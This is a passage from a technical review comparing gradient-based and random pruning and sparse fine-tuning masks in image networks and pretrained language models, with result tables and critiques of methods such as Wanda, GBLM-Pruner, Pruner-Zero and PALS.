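Random tickets match or beat the gradient scores in most rows. SNIP's lowest figures come from layers that kept only a few weights, and its results there varied widely between runs. These results show that choosing individual weights by gradient was unnecessary. However, Su and colleagues based their formula on the proportions that SNIP, GraSP and the lottery ticket procedure had produced, so the gradients may still have helped to find those proportions.

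Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, looked for an explanation in the distribution of the remaining weights. They measured how far this distribution shifts in each layer using the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For a ResNet-20 pruned with SNIP, the average distance was about 0.015 after either shuffling or redrawing, compared with 0.048 between SNIP and random pruning across the whole network. They suggest that similar distributions may lead to similar accuracy, but they don't claim that this is the full explanation.

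Random pruning and shuffling both keep a random sample of each layer's weights and differ only in the size of that sample. The larger distance for random pruning therefore probably reflects how many weights each layer keeps, which would be another sign that the proportion kept in each layer matters.

### Masks from trained networks

These results don't carry over directly to trained networks. When Frankle and colleagues pruned a trained ResNet-20 by magnitude, it kept its full accuracy up to 73.8% sparsity, but only up to 49% if they shuffled the mask or redrew the weights. Training gives individual weights different roles, and the mask then depends on those roles.

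The evidence for the weight-gradient product is weaker. SNIP's score, when applied to trained networks, did slightly better than its shuffled version on ResNet-20, about the same on VGG-16 and clearly better on ResNet-18. The long retraining that followed may have hidden some of SNIP's advantage, as retraining did in Laurent and colleagues' experiments. Shuffling GraSP's masks still made little difference, even after training.

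Frankle and colleagues also varied when they pruned, using one sparsity for each network. Masks based on magnitude became sensitive to shuffling when pruning came 5% to 16% of the way through normal training, and SNIP's masks behaved similarly. Accuracy rose as pruning moved later. Random pruning gave the same accuracy at any time, so extra training before pruning does not explain the improvement.

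Su and colleagues found a similar contrast with a method that trains the network, deletes the smallest weights and retrains the rest from their trained values. Their test was milder because they kept the mask and shuffled only the values of the remaining weights within each layer. On ResNet32 with 90% of the weights removed, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.1% to 92.4%, about the level of a network restarted from its initial weights. Computing the mask from a network trained on only half the data reduced accuracy to 93.0%.

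The proportion of weights kept in each layer still matters after training. On CIFAR-100 at 98% sparsity, choosing the largest weights across a whole trained VGG19 removed every weight in one layer and left accuracy at 1%, which is chance level. Choosing the largest weights within each layer, with proportions from Su and colleagues' formula, gave 71.6%. Random tickets with the same formula gave 69.0%. This 2.6-point difference combines the benefit of choosing particular weights and the benefit of starting from trained values.

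Lévai and Zombori (2020), in *Data-dependent Pruning to find the Winning Lottery Ticket*, compared pruning by magnitude with pruning by weight times gradient, both before and after training, using the mean absolute gradient over the training set. On VGG-11 and VGG-16, pruning after training was far better than pruning before it, and including the gradient gave a smaller improvement. Many weights in the last convolutional layer of the trained VGG-11 had gradients of exactly zero, for example because they belonged to ReLU neurons that never activated. The gradient score removed all of these weights, while magnitude kept the large ones. On ResNet-20, which had far fewer such weights, the two scores did equally well. The gradient score also removed different proportions of weights from each layer. Lévai and Zombori did not shuffle their masks, so some of the improvement may come from these proportions.

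### Searching for a whole mask

Frankle and colleagues left open whether any method could usefully choose individual weights before training. Later work suggests that it is possible, but not by scoring each weight once. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) hold the weights fixed and search for the whole mask together. Each weight has an adjustable probability of being kept. At each step, the method draws a soft mask with values between 0 and 1, measures how well the masked network performs and adjusts all the probabilities by gradient descent. A penalty pushes the expected number of remaining weights towards the target. Finally, the method keeps the weights with the highest probabilities.

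In one version, Arora and Teuscher ran this search on an untrained network, with the ordinary loss as its objective. On both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, accuracy fell when they shuffled the resulting masks within layers, redrew the weights or inverted the selection. The masks had layer proportions similar to SynFlow's, which suggests that they differ from SynFlow's in which individual weights they keep.

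The search also uses gradients, adjusting the probabilities with the same kind of weight-gradient product as SNIP. SNIP computes this product once, in the full network, while the search computes it thousands of times in heavily masked networks and can therefore pick up interactions that a single score misses.

Arora and Teuscher blame the failures of SNIP and GraSP largely on such interactions. They checked how well each method achieved its own aim on an untrained VGG-16. At high sparsities, SNIP's masks often preserved the initial loss less well than masks from lottery ticket rewinding, which are not meant to preserve it. Rewinding prunes by magnitude after repeated training and returns the remaining weights to their values from early in training. GraSP similarly failed to keep gradients large. When the search itself maximized the gradients, they became orders of magnitude larger but accuracy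 was still poor, so a better estimate would not have improved GraSP's accuracy much.

The main version of the search first trains the network briefly, then looks for a mask that keeps the pruned network's predictions close to those of the unpruned network. The table gives results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of the weights left.

| Method | Total training and search, in epochs | Accuracy |
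|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 160 | 67.7% |
| GraSP | 160 | 62.6% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.2% |
| Mask search, short | 180 | 79.0% |
| Mask search, full | 320 | 80.3% |
| Lottery ticket rewinding | 3,058 | 80.9% |

The comparison somewhat favours the search, because the network had already trained for 7.5 epochs before the search began, while the three scoring methods pruned it at the very start. At lower sparsities, the search is less accurate than lottery ticket rewinding. With 90% of the weights removed from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for rewinding. At 99%, the search was more accurate, but Arora and Teuscher had shortened the rewinding procedure on this network to reduce the computation required. They tested only image classifiers and leave open whether the method would work for language models.

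## Comparisons of pruning scores on pretrained language models

In the experiments on image classifiers, retraining hid much of the difference between pruning scores. Retraining a language model with billions of parameters takes so much computation that engineers often prune it once and use it without retraining. The loss just after pruning is then the loss of the model they use, so a better score helps more.

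Pruning a pretrained language model means deciding how much to remove from each layer and which weights to remove within it. Most methods remove the same share from every layer and use scores only to choose weights within layers. Gradients have helped slightly with that choice. There is much less evidence on using them to divide sparsity among layers, and the most striking result, a strongly negative one, has serious problems.

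### Local error in place of the loss

Wanda and SparseGPT, the two usual baselines, replace the model's loss with a local error. They take one layer at a time and measure how much pruning changes its outputs on calibration data. If W is the layer's table of weights, W′ its pruned version and X the inputs, the error is

‖W·X − W′·X‖²

which adds up the squared changes over all outputs and all tokens. The error is zero before pruning and can never be negative, so the unpruned weights sit at an exact minimum. It is also exactly quadratic. Two assumptions behind Optimal Brain Surgeon, which hold only roughly for the training loss, therefore hold exactly here, and leaving out the gradient loses nothing. The drawback is that the local error counts a change in any output of the layer as equally harmful, whatever it does to the model's predictions.

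Removing the weight w_ij, which connects input j to output i, changes output i by −w_ij·x_j on each token. Squaring this and summing over tokens gives w_ij²·‖x_j‖², the square of Wanda's score. Wanda therefore ranks weights by exactly how much removing each one alone changes the layer's output. This ranking can differ from ranking by magnitude because inputs in large language models can differ in size by a factor of 100. For example, removing a weight of 0.1 whose input is 100 changes the output by 10, while removing a weight of 1 whose input is 1 changes it by only 1, so magnitude would rank these two weights in the opposite order.

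Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, applied Optimal Brain Surgeon to the same local error. Their score is

w_ij² / [H⁻¹]_jj

where H = X·Xᵀ records how the inputs vary together. H depends only on the inputs, so the weights of every output can share one inverse. SparseGPT works through the inputs in blocks of 128. It removes the lowest-scoring weights in a block and adjusts the weights it has not yet reached to compensate, then scores the next block. On a model with 175 billion parameters this took less than 4.5 hours, and removing half of the weights hardly changed perplexity. Magnitude pruning of the same model collapsed beyond 30% sparsity.

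If the inputs are uncorrelated, [H⁻¹]_jj equals 1/‖x_j‖² and SparseGPT's score becomes the square of Wanda's. Wanda can be seen as SparseGPT without the interactions between weights or the adjustments to the remaining weights.

Wanda removes the same share of weights from each row of W, which contains the weights feeding one output. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* compares this with ranking all the weights in a layer together. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing half of the weights of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.68. No method adjusted the remaining weights in this test.

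| Score | Ranked within the whole layer | Ranked within each row |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 |
| SparseGPT's score | 7.91 | 7.41 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 7.26 |

Ranking all of a layer's weights together should give a smaller local error than ranking them within each row, because it restricts the choice of weights less, yet perplexity is worse. This suggests that errors in different outputs do not affect the model equally, so the scores are not comparable between rows. Ranking within rows did not help in image classifiers. SparseGPT's score is at a disadvantage here because it assumes that the other weights will be adjusted. With those adjustments, SparseGPT reaches a perplexity of 7.22.

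### Adding gradients to Wanda's score

The gradient of the model's loss contains information that the local error leaves out. Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Size*, used it in a method called GBLM-Pruner, which scores each weight by

|w|·‖x‖₂ + α·|w|·‖g‖₁

The first term is Wanda's score. In the second, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weight's gradients over 128 calibration texts, and α is 100 to compensate for the gradients being small. The method ranks weights within each row and leaves the weights it keeps unchanged.

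The table gives WikiText perplexity for LLaMA-2, the next generation of the same models. The last column uses the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero, because some graphics processors can run faster with it.

| Method | 7B, 50% sparsity | 13B, 50% sparsity | 70B, 50% sparsity | 7B, 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 | 5.47 |
| Magnitude | 16.03 | 6.83 | 5.36 | 37.77 |
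| SparseGPT | 7.00 | 6.03 | 4.25 | 10.82 |
| Wanda | 6.92 | 5.97 | 4.22 | 12.11 |
| GBLM-Pruner | 6.86 | 5.88 | 4.17 | 11.91 |

GBLM-Pruner gives lower perplexity than Wanda in every column, but by less than 0.1 at 50% sparsity. Replacing magnitude pruning with Wanda, which needs no gradient, lowers the 7B model's perplexity by about 9. GBLM-Pruner's small gain over Wanda is probably not due to the choice of calibration sample, since five samples gave perplexities between 6.86 and 6.89. Some of the gain may come from tuning. Das and colleagues tried nine values of α, and the main reported perplexity of 6.86 came from the best one. Values of 1 or less gave about the same perplexity as Wanda.

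Accuracy on other tasks shows a similar pattern. On six common-sense tests, GBLM-Pruner averaged 63.1% with LLaMA-7B, compared with 61.2% for Wanda. It led by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on the other four models compared.

### Which part of the gradient helps

Das and colleagues derived their score by putting the gradient back into Optimal Brain Surgeon. After dropping the interactions between weights and some small terms, they estimated the cost of removal as

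w²·‖x‖² − w·g

This formula has the same form as the second-order expansion of the loss, with Wanda's squared score in place of the curvature term. The formula actually used for pruning removes the square, changes the minus sign to a plus, and replaces g with a sum of absolute gradients, so it no longer estimates the change in loss.

They chose it because it worked best in a comparison of formulas on LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives some of their results at 50% sparsity. The summed gradient ranks weights in the same order as the mean gradient would.

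| Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight times summed gradient, absolute value | 119.72 |
| Magnitude times sum of absolute gradients | 7.17 |
| Magnitude times root of summed squared gradients | 7.09 |
| Derived formula, with α on the gradient term | 7.14 |
| Derived formula, with the gradient term's sign reversed | 7.04 |
| Wanda | 6.92 |
| Wanda plus α times the first row's score | 6.92 |
| Wanda plus α times the second row's score (GBLM-Pruner) | 6.86 |
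| Wanda minus α times the second row's score | 1,180.67 |

The weight-gradient product, in the top row, does far worse than magnitude, and adding it to Wanda's score changes nothing. This is consistent with the argument that gradients nearly cancel across examples in a well-trained model, leaving mostly noise. The derived formula also does worse than Wanda, and it improves when its gradient term is given the opposite sign from the one derived. This is evidence against the idea that the term corrects the estimate, although the factor α does not come from the derivation and may give the term too much influence.

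Gradients become useful only when their positive and negative values cannot cancel in the sum. Multiplying a weight's magnitude by the square root of its summed squared gradients ranks weights in the same order as ½F·w², the version of Optimal Brain Damage that replaces curvature with the squared-gradient score F. The successful gradient formulas therefore resemble second-order scores more than first-order ones, however they were derived.

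Gradient norms probably contain much of the same information as the input norms Wanda uses. A weight's gradient on each token is proportional to its input, so large inputs tend to produce large gradients. This would explain why the best formula without activations comes so close to Wanda (5.96 against 5.97 on the 13B model) and why combining gradients with activations adds little. Das and colleagues instead argue that activations largely repeat what the weights already show, while gradients add information about how sensitive the loss is to each weight.

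GBLM-Pruner is no better than Wanda at comparing weights in different rows, although it should be able to compare them if the gradient supplied the missing information about how much each output matters. Ranking all the weights in a layer together, instead of within each row, raises its perplexity from 6.86 to 7.45. Every formula that Das and colleagues tested includes the weight, so their results are not evidence for ranking by gradient magnitude alone.

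### An automated search for a formula

Small changes to a formula can raise perplexity from about 7 to over 1,000, as the table shows. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Pruner-Zero*, took this sensitivity as a reason to search for formulas automatically. They represented each formula as a tree that combines weights, activations and gradients through operations such as multiplication and square roots. Starting from 50 random formulas, their program repeatedly picked two good ones, swapped parts between them and made random changes. It then pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 50% sparsity with the new formula, measured perplexity on WikiText and discarded the worst formula in the collection. After 300 rounds the best formula was

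w²·σ(|g|)

where σ rescales the gradients to run from 0 to 1. The search was free to leave gradients out, but all seven of the successful formulas that Dong and colleagues list include them. None of the seven includes activations.

If the smallest gradient in a weight table is close to zero, σ divides all the gradients by nearly the same number and does not affect the ranking. The formula then ranks weights by w²·|g|, or equivalently by |w|·√|g|, which gives the gradient less influence than the weight-gradient product does. If one weight's gradient is 100 times larger than another's, the two tie when the first weight has a tenth of the second's magnitude. Under the weight-gradient product, they would tie when it has a hundredth.

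Pruner-Zero reached a perplexity of 6.26 on LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 6.42 for Wanda and 6.51 for SparseGPT. On the 70B model it reached 3.82, compared with 3.98 for both. On the original LLaMA-7B the figures were 6.95 for Pruner-Zero, 7.15 for GBLM-Pruner and 7.26 for Wanda. (The LLaMA-2 figures are not comparable with those of Das and colleagues, because the unpruned 7B model scores 5.12 here and 5.47 there.)

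The comparison favours Pruner-Zero. Dong and colleagues used WikiText to choose the formula, compute the gradients and test the result. Their figures for Wanda and SparseGPT are identical to those in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, where both methods used general web text for calibration. Some of Pruner-Zero's advantage may therefore come from calibrating on text similar to the test data. The formula also worked on other models, including the older OPT family, but those tests used the same dataset.

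The reported accuracies are less convincing. Pruner-Zero averages 59.6% over seven tasks on LLaMA-7B, against 54.2% for Wanda. On HellaSwag, however, the pruned model scores 69.1% and the unpruned model only 56.9%. Das and colleagues report 76.2% for the same unpruned model and 70.1% for Wanda, so Dong and colleagues seem to have scored their own method by a different convention from the baselines. OpenBookQA shows the same mismatch. Pruner-Zero's lower perplexity does not lead to a consistent gain in accuracy on the other five tasks, where the method leads Wanda by an average of 1.9 points with the 7B model but trails by 1.1, 0.3 and 0.2 points with the 13B, 30B and 65B models.

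### Gradients from one block at a time

Computing the gradient of the full loss means running backpropagation through the whole model. In *Wanda++* (2025), Yang, Zhen and colleagues avoid this by working on one block at a time, where a block is one of the repeated units that make up the model. They compute the gradient of the size of the block's output, ‖f(X)‖₂, and put it into GBLM-Pruner's formula in place of the loss gradient. A second stage adjusts the remaining weights so that the pruned block's output stays close to the original. Yang and colleagues tested each stage separately. These are WikiText perplexities at 50% sparsity:

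| Method | LLaMA-7B | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.68 | 7.27 | 6.39 |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 12.37 | 9.99 |
| GBLM-Pruner | 7.15 | 10.75 | 9.90 |
| Block gradient, no adjustment | 7.18 | 10.78 | 9.92 |
| Wanda's score, with adjustment | 7.07 | 9.86 | 9.34 |
| Block gradient, with adjustment | 7.02 | 9.25 | 9.22 |

On all three models, adjusting the weights helps more than changing the score. The gradient scores make a substantial difference only on OpenLLaMA-3B, which pruning with Wanda degrades the most.

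The block gradient does almost exactly as well as the loss gradient, even though it contains no information about which token was correct or how the rest of the model uses the block's output. This suggests that what gradients add to Wanda's score is probably not mainly information about the loss. Both kinds of gradient may help by measuring how strongly a weight's effect passes through the rest of its own block, which Wanda's score ignores.

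Pruning with the block gradient is also much faster than with GBLM-Pruner. Yang and colleagues pruned a 7B model in 55 seconds with Wanda, 147 seconds with the block gradient and 5,801 seconds with GBLM-Pruner. Das and colleagues report computing the loss gradients of a 7B model in only 71 seconds, so much of the difference may come from the implementation.

The advantage of gradients is inconsistent at higher sparsity. Yang and colleagues found that GBLM-Pruner did worse than Wanda at 60% sparsity (perplexity 10.37 against 9.71), better at 70% (54.60 against 76.17) and worse again at 80%, where both perplexities were around 2,000. Das and colleagues found GBLM-Pruner consistently better from 70% upwards on two newer models, but at 80% its perplexity was 193 on one and 836 on the other, so neither pruned model would be of much use.

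### Dividing sparsity among layers

All the comparisons so far used the same sparsity for every layer, so they don't show whether gradients can identify the layers that tolerate the most pruning. Jamshidi and Shvets (2026) tested this on LLaMA-2-7B in *PALS*. They computed an importance value for each of the 32 layers, then raised or lowered each layer's sparsity by 5 percentage points for every standard deviation between its value and the average. No layer could move more than 5 points from the 50% target. They chose which weights to prune within each layer using a version of Wanda's score.

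PALS measures a layer's importance by the 99th percentile of its absolute activations, on the theory that layers with very large activations should be protected. The PALS paper compares this score with two gradient measures, including the gradient norm, which is the square root of the layer's summed squared gradients.

| How they divided sparsity among layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 47.32 |
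| Sum of absolute weight-gradient products | 38.61 |
| At random, within 5 points of the target | 24.37 |
| Same sparsity in every layer | 12.92 |
| 99th percentile of activations (PALS) | 10.96 |

Jamshidi and Shvets conclude that gradients are worse than chance for this purpose. This is the opposite of the result for untrained image networks, where gradient scores set useful proportions for each layer but were little help in choosing weights within it.

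These figures are doubtful. The baseline of 12.92 for uniform Wanda is about twice the 6.42 in Wanda's own paper and the 6.92 that Das and colleagues obtained. SparseGPT and magnitude pruning are also two to three times worse than in those papers, and even the best result in the table is far worse than ordinary Wanda elsewhere. The unpruned model's perplexity of 5.33 is in the normal range. Jamshidi and Shvets depart from the original Wanda by averaging the absolute activations instead of using their norm, and they appear to rank weights across a whole layer instead of within rows. But ranking across each weight matrix raised perplexity only from 7.26 to 7.95 in Wanda's own paper, and neither change would affect SparseGPT, so something else seems to have damaged every model they pruned.

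The size of the differences is also surprising. Randomly changing layers' sparsity by at most 5 points almost doubled perplexity, from 12.92 to 24.37, while PALS with a limit of 15 points instead of 5 gave only 18.92. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compared uniform sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B with an uneven division in which the standard deviation of the share of weights kept was at least 46% of the mean. At 50% sparsity, perplexity was 6.58 with uniform sparsity and 6.66 with uneven sparsity. That method also adapts the remaining weights, which may hide some of the harm, but the increase is still far smaller than the one from random changes.

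The gradient and random results appear to be single runs, while PALS has nine runs and uniform Wanda eight. One random division is weak evidence about random divisions in general. In another table, Jamshidi and Shvets report 45.23 instead of 47.32 for what seems to be the same gradient-norm setting. Their repeated runs differed only in how they broke ties between equal scores, yet the standard deviation of perplexity was 0.59 for PALS and 0.40 for Wanda. Replacing the whole calibration sample changed GBLM-Pruner's perplexity by at most 0.03.

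The published formula for PALS adds the importance value to the sparsity target, which would prune important layers more heavily, but the text describes pruning them less. If the code for the gradient experiments followed the formula, the poor results would come from protecting the layers with the smallest gradients, and could count as evidence in favour of gradients.

The paper's accuracy results are unusually regular too. Across all four tests, magnitude pruning keeps 80.5% to 80.6% of the unpruned model's accuracy, Wanda keeps 91.7% to 91.8%, and PALS keeps 93.3% to 93.4%. Pruning normally affects some tasks much more than others. In Das and colleagues' results for LLaMA-7B, for example, Wanda keeps between 83% and 95%, depending on the test.

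### Two conjectures and the missing experiment

Jamshidi and Shvets offer two explanations for the failure of gradients and call both speculative. First, a layer may have small gradients because it has finished learning, not because it is unimportant, so a gradient-based method would prune it too heavily. Second, gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the weights, while pruning removes half of the weights at once.

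Both explanations are consistent with the mathematics of removing a weight, but neither fully accounts for results worse than random. If gradients were uninformative about layers, using them to allocate sparsity should work about as well as allocating it at random. To do consistently worse, gradient-based allocation would have to assign more sparsity to the layers that tolerate it less. The first explanation could produce this if the layers with the smallest gradients were also the most fragile, but Jamshidi and Shvets did not test this. The second explanation applies to every layer and gives no reason why the error should favour some layers over others.

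Other work suggests that how sparsity is divided across a model can matter, though not always. *GroupMask* (2026) removes weights from LLaMA-2-7B in groups and learns what share to remove from each part of the model. At 50% sparsity, the learned shares gave a perplexity of 8.30, compared with 10.02 when every part lost the same share. About half of the variation in the learned shares was between different types of weight matrix within a block. A method like PALS cannot reproduce this variation because it sets one sparsity for the whole block.

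*Maximum Redundancy Pruning* (2025) found that uneven division helped less as sparsity fell, and that the best division depends on the score used to choose weights within layers. The gradient measures in PALS might therefore work better with a gradient score than with Wanda's. At 20% sparsity, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found no benefit from uneven division when pruning one reasoning model with Wanda, but some benefit when pruning it by magnitude.

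None of these studies compares gradients with random division, so only PALS supports the claim that gradients do worse than chance. A convincing repeat would start from a Wanda baseline close to the published one, average over many random divisions, and test the gradient ranking in both directions to rule out a reversed sign.

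## Comparisons of gradient-chosen and random weights in fine-tuning

In theory, gradient magnitude is better suited to choosing which weights to train than which to delete, because training the weights with the largest gradients reduces the loss fastest at first. The natural control is a random mask that trains the same number of weights. When experimenters tune the learning rate separately for each kind of mask, the two usually perform similarly, and gradients help clearly only when very few weights are trained. Mrabah and colleagues found a consistent advantage for gradients in 2026, but they used the same learning rate for both masks.

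### Making a gradient mask

In most methods, experimenters first run examples from the new task through the pretrained model and compute gradients without changing any weights. They use the gradients to score each weight, select the highest-scoring fraction (often 1% or less), and train only those weights with an ordinary optimizer. Scoring adds little computation. *Refining Salience-Aware Sparse Fine-Tuning Strategies for Language Models* (Liu, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) used 1,024 examples for scoring, which is 0.26% of an epoch on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs.

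Classifiers need a new output layer that starts with random weights, and these weights affect the gradients in the rest of the model. Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, therefore trained the output layer alone before computing any scores.

The methods differ in how they score weights and where they allow training. FISH Mask, which Sung and colleagues introduced in 2021, averages squared gradients over examples. SIFT, from Song and colleagues, ranks weights by gradient magnitude in the first training batch. Gradient-based Parameter Selection selects some of every neuron's incoming weights, so no part of the network is completely frozen. Gradient-Mask Tuning repeats the selection during training, applying only the largest gradients at each update.

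Song and colleagues also tried random masks, and *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) describes the results as non-trivial. Non-trivial results are easy to get, since a pretrained model already has most of the abilities that a typical new task requires.

### Eight scores without a random control

Liu and colleagues compared eight scores on language models, training between 0.18% and 0.35% of the weights on GLUE tasks. The table shows the average result across tasks for four of the scores and for LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters.

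| Model | Gradient | Weight-gradient product | Squared gradient | Weight magnitude | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 86.9 | 86.2 | 82.9 | 77.9 | 86.8 |
| OPT-350m | 88.5 | 87.6 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| OPT-1.3b | 90.8 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| BERT-base | 87.4 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 74.3 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 90.3 | 89.0 | 89.1 | 65.7 | 90.2 |

(For squared gradients on OPT-125m, Liu and colleagues print an average of 72.3, but their six task results average 82.9.)

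Plain gradients came first on every model, although their lead over LoRA was only 0.1 to 0.7 points. None of the eight scores compared was random, so the results do not show whether choosing weights by score beats choosing them at random. Weight magnitude is a poor substitute for a random control. On RoBERTa, it reached only 15 on a sentence-similarity test where gradients reached 90, and a random mask may well do better.

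On MNLI with OPT-350m, choosing weights by gradient scored 83.9, while choosing them by squared gradient scored 35.5, close to the one in three expected from guessing. The two rankings must have come from different calculations, because squaring the same averaged gradient would not change the order of absolute values and would therefore produce the same mask. The squared version may average the squares of separate gradients, which favours weights with rare large gradients. The published formula for the plain gradient also lacks an absolute value, so the method may have selected only weights with large positive gradients.

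Selecting weights of one sign would probably not matter much. Another of the eight scores, −w·g, differs from |w·g| only in keeping the sign, and their averages on the four smaller models were within 0.8 points of each other.

Liu and colleagues also included both |w·g| and (w·g)², which again should produce identical masks, so differences between the two give a rough idea of the noise. They agreed exactly on most GLUE tasks, but when Qwen2-7B was trained on one conversation dataset, the resulting models scored 70.5 and 69.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This 1.4-point difference makes smaller leads on that exam hard to interpret. Averaged over two models and two training datasets, plain gradients reached 61.9, weight magnitude 61.7 and LoRA 61.5.

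The gradient mask had a much larger lead in mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on worked problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions. The model scored 21.1% before training. After training, it averaged 43.7% with the gradient mask, 35.9% with squared gradients, 34.7% with |w·g| and 34.0% with LoRA. Noise of the size seen on MMLU cannot explain that lead, but the learning rate might. Liu and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002 for every method, while Xu and Zhang found that LoRA worked best on LLaMA-2-7B at rates between 0.0001 and 0.001. When the rate is too low for most methods, the method that trains the weights with the steepest gradients has an advantage.

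### Random masks with their own learning rates

Ploner and Akbik removed this advantage by searching for the best learning rate separately for every method and task. If the best rate lay at the edge of the search range, they widened it and searched again. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on four language tasks with five random seeds, training as many parameters as the model has bias terms, roughly 0.1% of the total. The tasks were finding names in text (CoNLL-2003), matching questions to answers (QNLI), classifying sentiment (SST-2) and classifying questions (TREC-6).

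| Task | Random mask | Its learning rate | Squared-gradient mask | Its learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 90.9 | 0.007 | 90.7 | 0.0004 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 0.004 | 90.8 | 0.0001 |
| SST-2 | 93.4 | 0.007 | 94.0 | 0.0001 |
| TREC-6 | 97.2 | 0.007 | 95.8 | 0.001 |
| Average | 93.0 | | 92.8 | |

The random mask's higher average comes from TREC-6. On the other three tasks together, the squared-gradient mask was ahead by about 0.2 points. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Ploner and Akbik found that only LoRA (93.5) and full fine-tuning (94.3) were statistically significantly better than the random mask.

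Two of their other masks help explain why the choice mattered so little. One came from squared gradients on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no information about the new task, and still averaged 92.6. For the other, Ploner and Akbik fine-tuned the whole model with a penalty on changes, found the weights that had changed most, and trained those again from their pretrained values. This mask used much more information than any gradient taken before training could provide, but it averaged 93.1, only 0.1 points above random selection. This suggests that a better gradient score has little room to help on these tasks.

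The mask with the best average was chosen by dividing each weight's squared gradient on the new task by one plus its squared gradient on Wikipedia text. It also scored 93.1, and its small lead over the random mask was not statistically significant.

Random masks performed worse than gradient-chosen ones when very few weights were trained. Ploner and Akbik tested this by varying the size of the mask on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model with 279 million parameters, and measuring how well the model found names in English text.

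| Share of weights trained | Random mask | Squared-gradient mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 85.9 | 88.5 |
| 0.1% | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| 1% | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| 10% | 91.1 | 91.4 |

Gradient-chosen weights scored 2.6 points higher than random weights at the smallest size and were within 0.3 points of them at the others. Some of the lead may still come from the learning rate. In similar tests on RoBERTa-base, the smallest random masks did best with a rate of 0.1. This was the highest rate that Ploner and Akbik tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

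Small random masks also transferred poorly to German. Ploner and Akbik froze the English-trained model and trained only a new output layer to find names in German. With 0.01% of the weights trained on English, the German score was 31.5 for the random mask and 77.5 for the squared-gradient mask. At 1%, the scores were 79.3 and 79.9. Very large changes to a few random weights had apparently damaged the model's knowledge of German. In RoBERTa-base, however, squared-gradient masks did more damage than random ones when roughly 0.1% of the weights were trained. The ability to fill in missing words fell by 11.6 percentage points with squared gradients and 6.8 points with random masks.

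Xu and Zhang tested random masks on much larger models and also searched for the best learning rate. They used 1,000 training examples for each of 11 language tasks and placed the trainable weights in two matrices of each attention layer. The table gives average scores.

| What they trained | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
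| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, training a randomly chosen one in 100,000 weights nearly matched full fine-tuning. The main experiments did not include a gradient mask, but when a random mask already matches full fine-tuning, there is little room for another mask to do better.

Random selection left more room for improvement when there was more training data. OPT-1.3b was trained on all 27,300 examples for the reading task MultiRC. It scored 81.2 with full fine-tuning, 80.1 when only a random 0.1% of its weights were trained, and 74.5 with 0.01%. Xu and Zhang suggest that larger datasets require more trainable parameters to fit. They also expect random masks to work less well on more demanding tasks, so a good choice of weights may matter more for those tasks.

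Other studies of random masks also lack a comparison with gradient-chosen weights. Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, trained randomly chosen weights in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and described the method as quite competitive with LoRA. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) applied random masks to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its answers.

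*SliceFine* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for random masks. It assumes that the directions useful for a new task are spread evenly over the weights, a condition it calls spectral balance, so a random subset overlaps with those directions as much, on average, as any other subset of its size. For single weights, however, this assumption conflicts with the concentration of gradients that Song and colleagues found in RoBERTa. A better explanation for why random masks work may be that many different combinations of a pretrained model's weights can solve a task, including some that start with small gradients.

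### Few training images

The strongest evidence for choosing weights by gradient magnitude comes from Mrabah and colleagues, who fine-tuned three versions of CLIP on 11 image datasets with 1 to 16 training images per class. They selected about 0.1% of the weights, either at random or by gradient magnitude, trained them with sign steps, and repeated every run with three seeds.

Gradient masks gave higher average accuracy than random masks in all 15 combinations of model and number of images. The lead averaged 3.3 percentage points with fixed masks (range 2.0 to 4.5) and 4.4 points with masks renewed at every step (range 2.7 to 6.0). This is plausible given the earlier finding about noisy gradients, in which even the weights chosen from one image per class overlapped with those chosen from the full data 332 times more than chance would predict.

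Some differences were very large. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the smallest CLIP model gave these accuracies with fixed masks:

| Training images per class | Random mask | Gradient mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 50.9% | 79.1% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 82.6% |
| 8 | 64.1% | 85.9% |
| 16 | 74.2% | 90.7% |

Without any fine-tuning the model scored 35.8%, so random masks did help, but far less than gradient masks.

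### Do learning rates explain the disagreement?

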